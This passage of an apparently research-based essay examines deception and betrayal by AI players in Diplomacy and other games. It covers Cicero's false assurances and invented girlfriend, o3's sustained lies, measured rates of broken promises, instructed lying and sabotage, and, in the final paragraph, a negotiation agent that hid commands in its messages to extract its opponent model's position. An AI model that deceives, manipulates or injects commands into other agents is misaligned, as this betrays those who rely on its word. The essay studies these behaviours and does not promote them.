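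These results show that Cicero played well, but not how much its messages contributed. Meta's researchers compared its final orders with the orders it had planned at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken. Talking helped Cicero coordinate with other powers, raising the number of its support orders that matched another power's actual move from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players it was beating coordinated better, managing about 3.5.

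### Whether Cicero deceived its allies

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta's page about the system presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics. Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further and wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". The LessWrong post *we need to talk about cicero* interprets this as implying that Cicero could not deliberately deceive anyone.

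*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) examined transcripts of the games and concluded that these claims were false. When the audit later appeared in the journal *Patterns*, Park told Courthouse News that Cicero had become "a master of deception". According to the article, it was unclear whether Meta had lied or Cicero had become dishonest on its own. There is another possibility, since a system can write messages that match its current plan and still break many promises.

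Meta's team had already offered a similar explanation. In a public question session on Reddit in December 2022, the team, writing as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero sometimes fails to follow through because it "may change its mind", but that it does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. The session took place before the audit, so the team's answer doesn't address the particular cases that Park and colleagues found.

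Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, and they don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. By that standard, Cicero could count as deceptive if it regularly made promises and then dropped them when it recalculated its plan, even if every promise matched its plan at the time. But Park and colleagues also make the stronger charge of premeditated deception, meaning that Cicero already planned to break a promise when it made it.

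#### The plan with Germany against England

The best evidence for premeditation comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it approached England only after planning the betrayal with Germany.

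The order of the messages makes Meta's explanation hard to accept here. Cicero would have had to drop the attack, actually plan to protect England, and then return to the attack. A system that replans after every message could do this, but the explanation looks too convenient.

A more plausible explanation also involves no stored plan to deceive. The dialogue model could see Cicero's conversations with every player, including its agreement with Germany to attack England. It had learned from millions of human messages, and people who have just agreed to attack a player often reassure that player. The model could have reproduced this pattern without the planner ever calculating that reassuring England would help.

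The safeguards were also weak against this kind of promise. The contradiction filter checked only Cicero's orders for the current turn, but a promise to help if someone invades may concern a later turn. Intents for later turns came mostly from a model that imitated people. Meta also ran each conversation on a separate machine in these fast games, so Cicero's messages to England and Germany could have come from slightly different plans.

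The transcript doesn't include the intent behind Cicero's message to England, so it can't show which explanation is right. If the intent already included an attack on England, the message contradicted Cicero's plan and Meta's defence fails in this case. If it didn't, the promise may have been sincere in the narrow sense Meta had in mind. Either way, Cicero gave England a false assurance just after arranging to attack it, and a human player would reasonably call that deception.

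#### The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of military units, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. Park and colleagues present this as a betrayal rather than a premeditated lie. Meta's explanation fits this quite well, since Cicero could have planned to respect the zone when it agreed, then found a better plan a few messages later. Breaking the agreement was still a betrayal, and the phrase "never intentionally backstab" is misleading because the planner deliberately chose attacks whenever it expected to gain from them.

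In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. This sounds plausible as a motive, since the planner did predict the other players' moves, and predicting an attack could have changed its orders.

But the answer is poor evidence of the real reason for the attack, because the dialogue model received the planned orders without the planner's reasons for choosing them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions. The explanation might be correct, but the model was trained on many messages in which people explained why they had attacked an ally, and it would probably have produced a similar explanation even if the real reason were different.

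#### The invented girlfriend

Park and colleagues also report a lie unrelated to military plans. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

The source of the invented girlfriend is fairly clear. The planner dealt only in orders on the board, so it could not have chosen to mention a girlfriend as a strategy. Meta's researchers knew that the dialogue model invented details about personal life because people discuss such things during games. They had blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to prevent this, but the girlfriend message got through. It is the best example of conduct that Cicero inherited from human games, although it is the least political of the four cases.

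### How much talking helped Cicero to win

Park and colleagues chose striking examples, which can't show how often Cicero broke its word. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure this in 24 new games. Each had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The human players knew they were facing a program. They marked their own lies and any messages they received that they thought were lies.

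Before each negotiation, the human players entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers recorded Cicero's intents. The researchers then used software to extract proposed moves from the messages. If a player promised a move but didn't order it, this counted as a broken commitment. If a player ordered a move that someone else had suggested and that wasn't in the player's original plan, this counted as a successful persuasion.

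A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games even if they had been only as skilled as the human players. Cicero usually held more centres than people playing the same power. As Austria, for example, it finished with 7.9 centres on average, compared with 1.0 for human players.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
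|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer detected commitments than people did, but human players marked 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. These marks are poor evidence that Cicero was lying, because the players were bad at detecting lies and correctly identified only five lies in messages between humans. People were about twice as successful at persuading each other as Cicero was at persuading them.

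The low rate of broken commitments doesn't refute Park and colleagues either. About half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were false alarms, and it missed roughly three in ten real ones. More importantly, it checked only for promises of specific moves, so it could not detect a broken alliance or a deception built up over a long conversation. A promise to defend England if anyone invaded might not have counted. The figures do suggest that Cicero did not break its promises about specific moves unusually often.

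Wongkamjan and colleagues ran a more direct test of whether talking helps, using 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The researchers compared ordinary conversation, messages restricted to game actions, and messages picked at random from old human games. The restricted messages worked best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than the random ones, a difference small enough to be chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

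This partly supports their conclusion that Cicero wins mainly through strategy. Other copies of Cicero were the hardest players to persuade, so the experiment may underestimate what conversation can achieve with people. In the 24 games with people, the players knew about the program and became fairly good at recognising it, which probably made them less willing to listen to it. The original league did not have that problem, and conversation improved Cicero's coordination a little there.

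In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, more bluntly calls Cicero's talk over the course of a game "garbage" that repeats what Diplomacy players have said before and doesn't reflect what Cicero is doing. This seems to conflict with Meta's own test, in which experts judged about 93 per cent of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, even before filtering. The two judgements may concern different things, since a message can match the orders for one turn while the whole conversation gives a poor idea of what Cicero will do later.

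### Separating imitation from search

The search for better moves made Cicero stronger. In simulated games, a single Cicero scored 32.0 per cent against six agents that only imitated people, while a single imitator scored 4.5 per cent against six copies of Cicero. When Meta's researchers replaced the self-play estimates of expected score with estimates learned only from human games, Cicero's score against the imitators fell to 25.8 per cent.

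These tests measured winning, but it is harder to tell what caused the betrayals. When Cicero attacked Russia, the planner may have found an advantageous move that most people would have avoided, or it may equally have imitated human players, who often attack an ally in such a position. The planner's calculation combined both influences, and both would have favored a human habit that also wins games. The dialogue model wrote the words of a promise, but the planner supplied the orders that the words described.

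Cicero's betrayals are therefore neither purely inherited from human play nor purely emergent from its search for a higher score. An experimenter could separate the two influences to some extent by replaying the same positions with a different weight on human play. If Cicero broke fewer promises as the weight increased, the search would be the more likely cause. If the rate stayed the same, human habit would probably be enough to explain the betrayals. The same question is harder to answer for a general-purpose language model, which has no separate planner with a weight to adjust.

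## General-purpose models playing Diplomacy against each other

General-purpose models lack Cicero's planner and its training on human Diplomacy games, so their conduct in the game comes from their ordinary training, the rules and the prompt. In June 2025, the company Every launched its AI Diplomacy games, in which seven models at a time, from a pool of 18, competed for control of Europe. Each model could send up to five messages before each set of orders, and some games ran for 36 hours.

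Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) describes a game in which OpenAI's o3, playing Italy, told different players different false stories for more than 40 game years. It assured Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they were allies while arranging Germany's defeat. In what may be the same game, Gemini looked close to winning, so o3 organised a coalition against Germany. It secretly kept Germany alive, then changed course and won the game itself.

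o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany, according to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy*, which retells the builder's account and calls the model ChatGPT 3. Cicero's transcripts contain nothing like this, which is why its motives are so hard to determine. The diary is still imperfect evidence, because a model that writes about a deception afterwards may be inventing a motive, as Cicero may have done when it explained its attack on Russia. An entry written before the false message would be more convincing.

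Anthropic's Claude models had the opposite reputation. Every reports that they preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat, and wrote in a launch note that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone". Firstpost describes a game that fits this reputation badly, in which a Claude model began as Gemini's ally but changed sides because o3 had offered a four-way draw. o3 then eliminated Claude and won. Claude had abandoned an ally for a better offer, as Ben did in the coin game, though Claude hoped for a peaceful ending.

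Gemini 2.5 Pro won one game, and DeepSeek's R1 came close several times. R1's personality also changed with the country it played. It may have learned in training to write like a tsar or a sultan, or it may have been responding to its position, since the countries also differ in their neighbours and openings.

These selected stories are good evidence that a general-purpose model can keep up a deception for many turns, but they don't show how often it does. Nobody counted how many promises o3 broke or how often Claude passed up a chance to betray another player. Even the number of games is uncertain, since Every mentions dozens, Firstpost 15 and the launch note "countless". Entertainment was also one of Every's reasons for building the games, and a long deception is more fun to watch than an alliance that holds.

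### Putting every model in the same position

Duffy and colleagues, whose lead author built Every's games, ran a more controlled version. The model under test always played France. Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, played the other six powers. Each tested model played 20 games, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders, and the games stopped at the end of 1925. The score for a game was

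*Y*(alive) + *SC* + *W* × (*Y*(max) − *Y*(win)).

Here *Y*(alive) is the year in which France was eliminated, or the last year of the game if it survived. *SC* is the number of supply centres it held then, and *W* is 1 if it won and 0 otherwise. Judging by the published scores, years are counted from 1900. If France reached 1925 with 14 centres, it would score 25 + 14 = 39. If it won in 1920 with 18 centres, it would score 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

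On this measure, o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 40.6, and Mistral-Small averaged 31.1. For a France that survives without winning, a score of 41 corresponds to about 16 centres and a score of 31 to about 6. The score rewards survival, territory and early victory, so keeping a promise raises it only by helping with one of those.

In the harness, each model rated its relationships with the other powers from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally) and updated the ratings after each round of negotiation. Most ratings started near neutral and moved towards the extremes. As a model gained centres, it increasingly rated everyone else as an enemy, although the others' ratings of it stayed closer to neutral. Claude Opus 4 was the exception, and its ratings did not become hostile in the same way. This modestly supports Every's stories about Claude, although a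 model can still attack a power it has just rated as a friend.

o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even with a large army, while Kimi-K2 did not. Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relations were holding o3 back by making it reluctant to take centres from allies. They therefore ran the same games without messages. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which is well within chance, to 3.1 points, which is probably not.

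This supports their idea less than it seems to, because one statistically significant result and one that isn't can easily come from the same underlying gap. The published p-values imply that the lead grew by about 2.5 points, with a standard error of nearly 3, so the whole change could be due to chance. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the description of o3 as a master manipulator, because if its messages were so effective, its lead should have been larger when it could send them.

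### Counting broken promises

To measure betrayal, Duffy and colleagues examined eight games for each of four models, again looking only at France. They used two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as judges. The first read France's messages, picked out promises and sorted them into four types:

- Neutrality promises, to stay out of a conflict.
- Defence promises, such as non-aggression pacts and offers of protection.
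- Offence promises, to attack someone together.
- Support promises, to back another power's units.

If a message contained several possible promises, only the one in which the judge had most confidence counted. The second judge then read France's next orders and decided whether France had kept that promise.

| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Offence | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
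| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

The table shows the share of promises that the judge marked as broken. The approximate totals for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are calculated from each model's rate for each type of promise and the number of promises of that type it made.

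On these figures, even the most reliable of the four models broke more than a third of its promises, a share that Duffy and colleagues call its betrayal rate. All four broke support and offence promises most often. The researchers interpret this as an emergent understanding of strategic cost, in which models offer promises they can easily keep and break those that would most limit their freedom.

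### Treachery or incompetence

But promises of neutrality are also the easiest to keep by accident. Under the basic prompts, many of the smaller models ordered their units to hold more than half the time. A player that leaves its armies in place will keep nearly every promise not to attack and break nearly every promise to attack together. That would produce much of the pattern in the table without any strategy.

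Promises to support another power's units pose a further problem, because the harness leaves those orders off its list of possible orders and the model has to work them out for itself. For example, if France promises to help Germany's army in the Ruhr take Belgium, it has to write "A PIC S A RUH - BEL", which names its own army in Picardy, the German army and the destination, but isn't on the list. According to the prompt, the model also won't see the full negotiation when it writes its orders, so its plan may omit a promise that it left out of its own summary.

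The game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of all orders. Support orders were invalid more often than most, but rejections alone can't explain why the models broke 66 to 76 per cent of their support promises. However, a model that finds support orders hard to write may never try, and the judge counted a failure to act as a breach. Only about half of the orders to support a move succeeded, which may partly reflect the models' difficulty with them, but an enemy can also block a support order that France wrote correctly and in good faith.

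The first judge was also given a broad definition of a promise, which included phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." and offers of the form "If you..., then I...". But a proposal to attack Munich together isn't a promise if Italy declines it, and France isn't bound by a conditional offer if the other player doesn't meet the condition. The second judge was told to look at the sender's later actions, but wasn't explicitly told to check whether the other player had agreed or done its part.

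Duffy and colleagues checked the judging by having GPT-4o judge the same 50 messages at three settings for randomness. The three runs agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given these figures, chance alone would have produced about 68 per cent agreement. The model was therefore only moderately consistent with itself, and consistency does not show that its judgements were correct. They report no comparison with human judges.

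Offence and support promises account for 66 to 79 per cent of the recorded breaches, depending on the model. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke about 13 per cent of its neutrality and defence promises, Mistral-Small 26 per cent, Qwen3 27 per cent and Kimi-K2 36 per cent. A model has to order an attack to break most of these promises, so these breaches are better evidence of betrayal. These lower rates are a more sensible starting point than the totals, but they don't measure betrayal exactly, because the defence category includes offers of protection that a passive player can fail to honour, and the rates leave out broken support promises, some of which were surely deliberate.

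These results show that the models differ in more than competence. Kimi-K2 was about as bad as the others at keeping support promises but much worse at leaving neighbours alone. Nearly half of its promises were offence promises, which concern joint attacks, but that does not explain its high overall rate of broken promises. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini-2.5-Flash, it would still have broken about 48 per cent of them.

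#### Betrayals that the count missed

The count also missed some real betrayals, because the second judge looked only at the next set of orders. In autumn 1906 of one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to withdraw from Tyrolia and Venice in return for peace. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, obeyed, but France invaded in spring 1908. France wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany was in place to threaten Italy and that a move to Rome would prepare further expansion. The invasion was clearly not the result of a badly written order, but France's orders just after the offer may well have seemed to keep the promise.

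o3's long deceptions would have escaped in the same way if anyone had looked for them. Duffy and colleagues tracked promises for neither o3 nor any Claude model, so the models with the most famous reputations for treachery and loyalty have no figures at all.

Researchers could separate deliberate betrayals from mistakes using records the harness already keeps. After each negotiation, the model must record which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. If it planned to make an agreed move but then failed to order it, that would be a mistake or a change of mind. If it had already decided not to make the move, that would be a betrayal, and also a deception if it repeated the promise after deciding. The second judge also labelled breaches as strategic, opportunistic, under pressure or chaotic, but the published rates combine all four.

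### Surrendering to a stronger player

Duffy and colleagues contrast Kimi-K2's treatment of Italy with a game in which it played Turkey against o3's Russia. o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 gave in, although Turkey could still have defended itself, and Russia then attacked Ankara as well. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weak models and submits to strong ones. The comparison is hard to trust because Kimi-K2 was a dominant France in one game and a threatened Turkey in the other. Swapping the opponents while keeping the positions the same would test the conclusion properly.

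At the end of that game, o3 offered Turkey, played by Kimi-K2, an honourable exit if it disbanded its last fleet. Kimi-K2 accepted, asked o3 to keep its word, and told o3 what it knew of Italy's plans as a parting gesture. Turkey was about to leave the game, so it could gain nothing from honour or from helping its conqueror. The payoffs don't explain the gesture, but such gestures are common in stories about defeated rulers. Although this is only one game, the gesture looks more like inherited conduct than anything in the table of broken promises does.

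### The instructions to expand

Duffy and colleagues write that scheming and betrayal emerge in these models without specialised training, but the models still had instructions. Even the basic prompt set world domination as the goal, instructed each power to "Expand aggressively" and discouraged holding. The order prompt set 18 supply centres as the only acceptable result. The prompt asking for a model's intentions also came close to raising betrayal as an option, because it included a reminder that one may or may not fulfil a promise. Duffy and colleagues say in their ethics statement that the framework "intentionally elicits" alliances and betrayal.

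The rewritten prompts that made Mistral-Small hold less often show how much such wording can matter. Each revision added to the effect:

| Prompt | Main change | Holding orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 58.9% |
| First revision | Ranked actions, with support for a model's own attacks ahead of support for allies | 45.8% |
| Second revision | Described most holds as wasted turns and failed attacks as useful | 40.8% |
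| Third revision | Claimed that holding never wins, and required a list of centres to capture | 24.1% |

With the last prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, compared with three of ten before, and captured nearly twice as many centres. The sample is small, but a jump of that size is unlikely to be chance. Bold language may not account for all of the improvement, because the last version also included more examples of how to write support orders, and the models made fewer errors with it.

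Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025) reports that aggressive prompting similarly turned OpenAI's GPT-5 from "a patsy into a formidable contender". Claude Sonnet 4 played well without it, so models differ in how much their play depends on how the prompt is worded.

None of this shows that the prompts caused the broken promises, because Duffy and colleagues measured holding, winning and the success of orders under the new prompts, but not promise-keeping. More aggression could have led models to attack their allies more often, but it could equally have led them to keep more of their promises to attack together, since they would be holding less often. Running the promise tracker on all four prompts could have helped show which happened.

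*Welfare Diplomacy* describes a variant of the game in which players balance conquest against the welfare of their own people. Language models given only instructions, with no training for the game, achieved high total welfare in it. This suggests that models don't pursue conquest equally in every version of Diplomacy. But the variant changes both the payoffs and the text that the models read, so the result can't separate the effect of the new incentives from the effect of the gentler wording.

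### Lies, apologies and reasons

Duffy and colleagues also tested which kinds of talk could repair a bad relationship. They set up a 1920 game position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4.1-mini took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials for each method. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy after one negotiation phase.

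Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time and, like sincere apologies, did better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which hardly worked. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini rarely succeeded with any of these methods.

The lying was instructed, so the experiment shows that lying to Mistral-Small can help a player, but not whether a model would choose to lie. The success of apologies is more surprising, because an apology changes nothing on the board and a player who cared only about centres would want to know what Turkey was going to do next. People do soften when someone apologises, and Mistral-Small may have learned this from them. But an apology in Diplomacy usually comes with a promise to behave better, which would interest a calculating player too. The experiment counted only changes in Mistral-Small's stated rating, so it doesn't show whether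 Mistral-Small also treated Turkey better in its moves.

### How people and models negotiate

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared models' messages with those of human players, which should be similar if models simply reproduce human players' politics. They sorted messages by eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and expressing personal thoughts. They used a small language model to sort the messages from 4,000 human games, after checking language-model judges against three experts on 128 messages.

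The researchers then took 1,000 negotiation phases from the human games and used three fairly small models to write one player's reply to the other's last message. All three models offered less reassurance and expressed fewer personal thoughts than people did, and their attempts at rapport tended to be stock phrases about continuing to work together. The human players teased each other, hedged and sulked, and one wrote of some rivals that "as long as they die, I'm content".

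The model furthest from human style was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Li and colleagues think its focus on mathematics and programming may be responsible. If so, this is a small example of post-training moving a model away from the human characters it learned in pretraining. But Magistral, the closest of the three to human style, is also a reasoning model and has three times as many parameters, so the explanation can't simply be that reasoning training makes models less human.

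Next, Li and colleagues trained the models further on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the player went on to gain centres. All three moved closer to human style, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but still fell short on reassurance and personal thoughts.

The missing warmth may not matter much for winning. In the human games, players who used any of the eight tactics more often tended to gain more centres, but they also wrote more. After Li and colleagues controlled for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gaining centres, while reassurance was associated with losing them. These are correlations, and losing may lead players to offer or receive more reassurance.

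The study is evidence against one simple version of inheritance, in which a model starts with the habits of a seasoned Diplomacy player. But it measured only the style of single replies. The models did not choose orders or betray anyone, and a model can write like a polite assistant while planning like a ruthless player. A model could also have inherited its strategy from histories and novels rather than from Diplomacy forums.

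### Results from newer models

The models in these Diplomacy games were released in 2025 or earlier, and their error rates in particular may already be outdated. There are few results for newer models. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists 15 models, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 60 per cent, o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57. CodeSOTA doesn't explain how the games worked or what the percentages mean, and it doesn't measure honesty. The scores are at most weak evidence that o3 remained competitive with later models and that a Claude model could score nearly as well.

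*Age of LLM* (2026) has a clearer method but uses a different game, in which two players fight with armies and nuclear weapons and have limited information about each other. Its prompt gave the models little beyond the rules, but pushed them to seek victory. Across 54 matches between 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the players sent many diplomatic messages but almost never trusted them, and they accepted a peace offer only once. About 58 per cent of illegal actions came from errors about the hidden or current state of the game, so newer models also based moves on a misunderstanding of the board.

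The lack of trust in the two-player game is weak evidence about alliances in seven-player Diplomacy, where two players can both gain by attacking a third. In a two-player game, a model playing to win has good reason to doubt any offer from its only opponent.

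## Smaller games of trust, bargaining and elimination

In Diplomacy, a betrayal is often hard to tell from a mistake. Much of this confusion can be avoided with smaller games, in which a player picks one of two moves, haggles over a price or casts a vote. Researchers know the payoffs exactly, can run thousands of rounds, and can change one feature, such as the length of the game, while keeping the rest the same. But small games leave out much of what makes Diplomacy political, and the smallest don't let players send messages.

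### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the standard payoffs:

| A player's own move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 points | 0 points |
| Defect | 5 points | 1 point |

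Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. The two sellers face the same problem. Defecting here is not betrayal in the sense used for Diplomacy, because the players have promised nothing.

Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end after each round. The chance of continuing, δ, acts as a discount factor, so the grim-trigger calculation applies again. Against an opponent that never forgives, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) and permanent defection 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation does at least as well when δ is 0.5 or more. With a 10 per cent chance of ending, δ is 0.9, and cooperation is worth 30 points compared with 14 for defection. With a 75 per cent chance, cooperation is worth 4 points and defection about 5.3.

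Most of the tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The classic strategies included tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Each player played all the others. Over five phases, strategies that scored above average gained copies in the next phase, while weak ones died out. Before each move, the models saw the payoffs, the chance of the match ending and the history of the match. They had instructions to maximise their total score and to give their reasoning before the move.

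The table shows how often the newer models cooperated, depending on what happened in the previous round. The last three rows cover three language models that played mainly against each other.

| Model and chance of ending | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only the model defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 10% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 25% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% |
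| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini among models, 10% | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash among models, 10% | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku among models, 10% | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% |

All three models almost always kept cooperating once cooperation was under way, but they differed in what they did after it broke down. Gemini rarely cooperated again after its opponent defected, and when it had defected against a cooperator, it usually defected again. Claude returned to cooperation nearly two-thirds of the time in both situations.

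The difference was largest when matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Gemini cooperated in only 2.2 per cent of its moves and grew from two copies to 16, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 95.7 per cent and died out. In one match, GPT-4o-mini's stated reason was that cooperating could "foster trust", although the match would probably end after that round. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this unconditional cooperation, which is a little overstated because the model retaliated in five of the roughly six cases where it had been exploited and the match continued.

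They call these patterns strategic fingerprints and describe Gemini as "Machiavellian", but the evidence for lasting personalities is weaker than that language suggests. They ran each tournament only once, and some of the rates are based on few moves. GPT-4o-mini's rise from 33 to 56 per cent after its own defections, for instance, comes from fewer than a hundred cases at the higher chance of ending. Its forgiveness also tripled when it played mainly against other language models. The rates are based only on the previous round, so a reliable partner's first defection counts the same as a habitual defector's tenth. A player could therefore look more forgiving just because it met better partners. Still, Gemini was less forgiving than GPT-4o-mini in every tournament, including one that kept reintroducing a player that moved at random.

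### Forgiveness and taking turns

GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, was far less forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had it play ten rounds against a program that defected once and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. It behaved the same way when the researchers changed the names or order of the options, or paid in dollars or coins instead of points.

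They then told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. This suggests it had understood the pattern and was taking advantage of it. Because the players knew when the game would end, game theory recommends defecting in every round, by reasoning backwards from the last one.

But when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again in round three. People also forgive more readily when they know that others can make mistakes. The warning didn't change the payoffs or the number of rounds, and a player that cared only about points would still have done best by defecting. GPT-4 therefore seems more likely to have learned this response from people than to have calculated it, although it may also have taken the warning as a hint that the experimenters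 wanted it to forgive.

GPT-4 behaved less like people in a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to go to the same event but one prefers football and the other ballet. People who play this repeatedly often take turns. GPT-4 did not do so when it played against a program that alternated. It coordinated better when the prompt asked it to predict the other player's choice before making its own. The version that Akata, Schulz and colleagues published in 2025, which adds games against people, also reports better scores with this method.

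Taking turns is a familiar human custom and would have earned GPT-4 more points, so a model that had simply absorbed human habits should have found it easily. Some later models coordinated better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which assigned personalities to its players, Claude 3.5 reached almost perfect coordination in the same game by the final rounds, GPT-4o did moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. GPT-4's failure was therefore not a general limit of language models. However, this does not show that Claude had learned to take turns, because coordinating on one option every time would also count as success.

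### Bargaining among six parties

Coalitions need at least three players. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) introduced a game in which six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. They must settle five issues, such as its funding and location. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total that it will accept. In the basic game, a deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and a funder with a veto. Only about 55 of the 720 possible deals meet this condition.

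After 24 turns of discussion, the proposer makes a final offer. All six parties were copies of GPT-4, and the researchers instructed some to be greedy or hostile. A greedy party tried to maximise its own score while still seeking a deal. A saboteur earned more if the talks failed, and was instructed to isolate one party by promoting deals that the party would oppose but others might support.

| Instructions to the parties | Successful final deals |
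|---|---|
| All compromise | 81% |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% |
| Saboteur that chooses its own victim | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |

Each row comes from about 20 games, so only the collapse under a greedy proposer is clearly too large to be chance. A saboteur with an assigned victim did the most damage when its interests matched those of the proposer and the funder. The three then formed a powerful coalition, and the victim scored lower in the final deal. When the saboteur chose its own victim, the other parties often ignored the saboteur and moved towards what the majority preferred.

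The saboteur was following instructions when it formed these coalitions, since the prompt supplied both the goal and the method. It still had to work out which deals would isolate its victim, without seeing anyone else's scores. GPT-4 could do this and GPT-3.5 could not, so the experiment measures whether a model can carry out sabotage more than whether it is inclined to.

The cooperative players were also following instructions. The cooperative prompt in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), a later attempt to repeat the work, tells each party to "empathize with other parties' concerns" and look for an outcome in which everyone wins. In the original study, the success rate among GPT-4 players told to compromise ranged from 15 to 81 per cent depending on which intermediate steps the prompt asked them to write out, a wider range than any saboteur produced.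 A negotiation between language models may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to greed or hostility.

### Warm and dominant negotiators

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents bargained with each other about 120,000 times, over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer. Another model, GPT-4.5, rated how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and attention to one's own interests).

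Warm agents reached agreement more often and left their counterparts more satisfied. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, warm agents also earned more points overall. But in the negotiations that ended in a deal, they took a smaller share and dominant agents took a larger one.

The result for completed deals may partly reflect which deals each kind of agent completed. If a cold agent walks away from a poor offer and a warm agent accepts it, the poor deal lowers the warm agent's average, while the cold agent's failed negotiation isn't counted. The entrants also wrote their own prompts, so warm prompts may have differed from the others in other ways, such as the quality of their planning.

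The overall winner's prompt made it work out at length its priorities, its limits and the other side's likely aims before it sent a message. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations. Another agent took the largest share of the value by hiding commands in its messages that made the opposing model reveal its bargaining position, a method that would not work on people. It then answered any offer worse than that position allowed with "how am I supposed to do that?" Its counterparts' satisfaction ratings put it in the bottom 4 per cent.

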